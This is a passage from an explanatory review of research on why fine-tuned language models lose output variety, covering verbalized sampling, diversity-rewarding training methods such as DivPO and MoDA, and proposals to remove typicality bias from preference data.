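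A list might help because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which would not depend on what raters like. Zhang and colleagues also had models write one answer per turn, with requests such as "Tell another joke about coffee". This raised the score for jokes to 57.6, almost as high as the plain list did, but the score for poems only to 14.9. Seeing earlier answers may therefore explain nearly all of the list's benefit for jokes and about half for poems.

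Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with asking the model for all possible answers. They measured coverage, which is the total quality of the different answers in a set as a share of the best possible total. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, coverage is the share of all valid answers that the model gives. The table shows coverage after 50 answers.

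| Request | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. The original prompt did worse than the plain request in all four. Most of these answers were short, so the probabilities may still help with poems and stories.

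Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, independently tested verbalized sampling on fiction with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It raised variety to 1.4 to 1.9 times the level from ordinary requests. They did not test requests for a plain list, so their result confirms the gain but does not show what causes it.

### What the extra variety costs

Liu and colleagues found that answers tend to get worse further down a list. When they picked a model at random for each question, answers requested one at a time had an average quality score of 4.9, compared with 3.7 for answers requested all at once. On another set of questions, the listed answers were about a third as long as those requested individually. A reward model gave the quality scores, so part of the drop may be due to a scoring bias towards longer or more conventional answers.

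Zhang and colleagues also found that the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less in larger models. In those models, asking for some reasoning first or spreading the request over several turns improved quality. In Xu and colleagues' tests, quality rose along with variety.

Factual correctness hardly suffered. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, and nearly all the answers they got were still correct. The proportions also became more realistic in one sense. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12), rather than to the states' populations.

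### Whether a prompt can undo the loss

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling retains 66.8% of the base model's variety, based on one task, writing poems, and one model, Tulu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4 for variety. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, a form of preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 at every stage.

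The 66.8% includes variety that ordinary requests had also kept. Verbalized sampling recovered about 56% of the variety that ordinary requests had lost. It also raised the score from 20.8 to about 30 before Tulu had received any preference training, so it must counteract some narrowing that preference training did not cause. About 70% of the loss with ordinary requests occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

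DPO halved the variety of single poems but barely changed the variety under verbalized sampling. In this model, preference training seems to have changed which poem comes first more than which poems the model can write. Raters' typicality bias could explain this, but so could any other cause that makes one answer the most likely.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But the only remedy they tried was switching off the model's reasoning. They never asked for several answers at once, so their experiment does not rule out verbalized sampling as a remedy. Zhang and colleagues changed the request, which does not help a user who asks an ordinary question and gets the stock answer.

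*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to settling the matter. It compares base and tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once recovered some of the variety lost in tuning, but not all of it. The rest may not all be worth recovering, since it includes some bad or off-topic stories.

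### Changing the demonstrations

Springer and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that change a single suspected cause. They made training sets of about 200,000 stories each, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, from a collection of two million short synthetic stories. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the same kind of model on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. No rater compared any outputs, so narrow demonstrations are enough to narrow a model.

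It also matters whether the training data varies the solutions to each problem or only varies them across the whole set. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, published in 2026, tested this on models that could solve problems with or without code. The model increasingly settled on a few ways of reasoning when the data contained both methods overall but not for each problem, and kept its range when each problem came with varied solutions. A typical set of demonstrations, with one good answer per request, could therefore narrow a model even if the set as a whole is varied.

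Xu and colleagues applied the same principle to fiction. They collected several stories for each prompt from different models and selected those that differed most. Training on these stories raised variety by 9 to 11 points compared with standard fine-tuning, across two models and two tests. Quality fell by one or two points in three of the four comparisons and rose by nearly three in the other.

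Their full method also adds random noise to the model's internal representation of certain markers in the request, during both training and use. The model learns to write a different story when the noise is different. For Qwen's stories, this raised quality from 41.8 to 51.0 and variety from 40.1 to 41.4. Because developers had already tuned both models, the experiment shows that varied demonstrations can restore variety but doesn't show that narrow ones had removed it.

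Springer and colleagues' own remedy tries to keep a model's choice of subject separate from what it learns about answering well:

1. Label passages of the original training text with tags for features such as topic, place and characters, and train the base model to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During supervised fine-tuning, show the model the tags for each good answer, but train it only on the answer and, with rare exceptions, not on the tags.
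3. In use, let the model generate tags first and then write an answer to fit them.

The model learns from the demonstrations how to write a story, but still chooses subjects much as it did before. On a measure of variety in stories, the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 8.30, compared with 8.56 for the ordinary base model and 6.88 for the model with standard fine-tuning. The method therefore closed about 85% of the gap between those two. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. The main drawback is that developers must label the original training text and retrain the base model.

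This remedy directly targets the effect of narrow demonstrations, so its success supports that explanation for the models tested. It provides no evidence about preference training, which these models never had. It also doesn't rule out that raters influenced the models indirectly, through demonstrations written by other chatbots.

### Paying for difference

Other methods change what preference training rewards, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes several. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) selects preference pairs so that the preferred answer is both good and rare. Another method rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

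DivPO nearly reverses typicality bias, because it marks the less typical of the good answers as preferred. If this increases variety, the direction of the preference pairs matters. But the same pairs, like MARA's extra reward for rare answers, would also counteract a loss of variety caused by narrow demonstrations or by an objective that favours a single answer, so the original raters may not have caused the loss.

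*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a form of mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. The model answers each request six times, with instructions that can be as brief as "You are role 3". A reward model scores each answer. Answers that reach a minimum score also get a bonus, which grows with the difference in meaning between the answer and the most similar of the other five. The minimum depends on how well the original model answered the same request. Penalties discourage the model from making its answers different simply by writing at excessive length or switching language.

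Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, and the original Qwen3-8B named 18. On a 0-to-1 measure of variety in meaning, MoDA scored 0.482 and the best version of DivPO scored 0.274. MoDA's average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7.0 points higher than DivPO's, so DivPO also improved on the original by about 3 points.

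MoDA still uses a reward model to score quality, so any typicality bias in that model remains. Answers became more varied anyway, which shows that a biased reward model need not produce repetitive answers if the objective also rewards variety. This result doesn't show how much the bias had contributed to the earlier lack of variety.

### Removing the bias from preference data

The most direct test would remove typicality bias from a set of preference pairs, retrain a model on them and check whether its answers become more varied. No published experiment seems to have done this for language models, and Zhang and colleagues leave the correction of reward models to future work. In image generation, correcting a reward model's bias toward glossy images did restore variety, but that bias was at least partly the reward model's own error.

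Experiments on formatting show why the test would be difficult. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model chose answers with bold type 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. Removing every format-biased example from its training data only partly reduced the bias and made the model substantially worse at a general test of judging answers, presumably because the discarded pairs contained useful information about quality.

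Giving pairs different weights may do less damage than discarding them. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used estimates of how each pair affected a reward model's errors to reweight the pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the better-styled answer was wrong, and overall accuracy held steady. The new weights also made the reward model worse on some safety questions. Wang and colleagues traced this decline to a small class of pairs and confirmed it by experiment, evidence of a kind that the argument about typicality lacks.

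Extra training might improve a model for unrelated reasons, so any such test also needs a control. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used GPT-4o to add superficial features to rejected answers without changing their substance, then trained reward models on the new pairs. These models were less influenced by superficial features than reward models given the same amount of ordinary preference data, so the benefit came from the targeted pairs and not merely from more training.

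*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also varied the amount of bias in preference data, training models on sets with one, three or five biased choices for every unbiased one. With its correction, the models were better at picking rational answers than before training, even when trained on the most biased set. The study did not measure variety, but the same design would suit a study of typicality.

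Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, and the more typical answer wins 590 of them. Giving each of those 590 pairs a weight of about 0.69 would make their total weight equal to that of the other 410. Researchers could then tune copies of one model on the original data, on the balanced data and on data with the same weights assigned at random. If raters' typicality bias narrows the range of the model's answers, only the balanced data should make them more varied and less probable under the base model. The researchers would first need independent judges to confirm that the paired answers were equally clear, complete and correct. Otherwise the new weights would also reduce the reward for clear writing, and the model's answers might be more varied only because they were worse.
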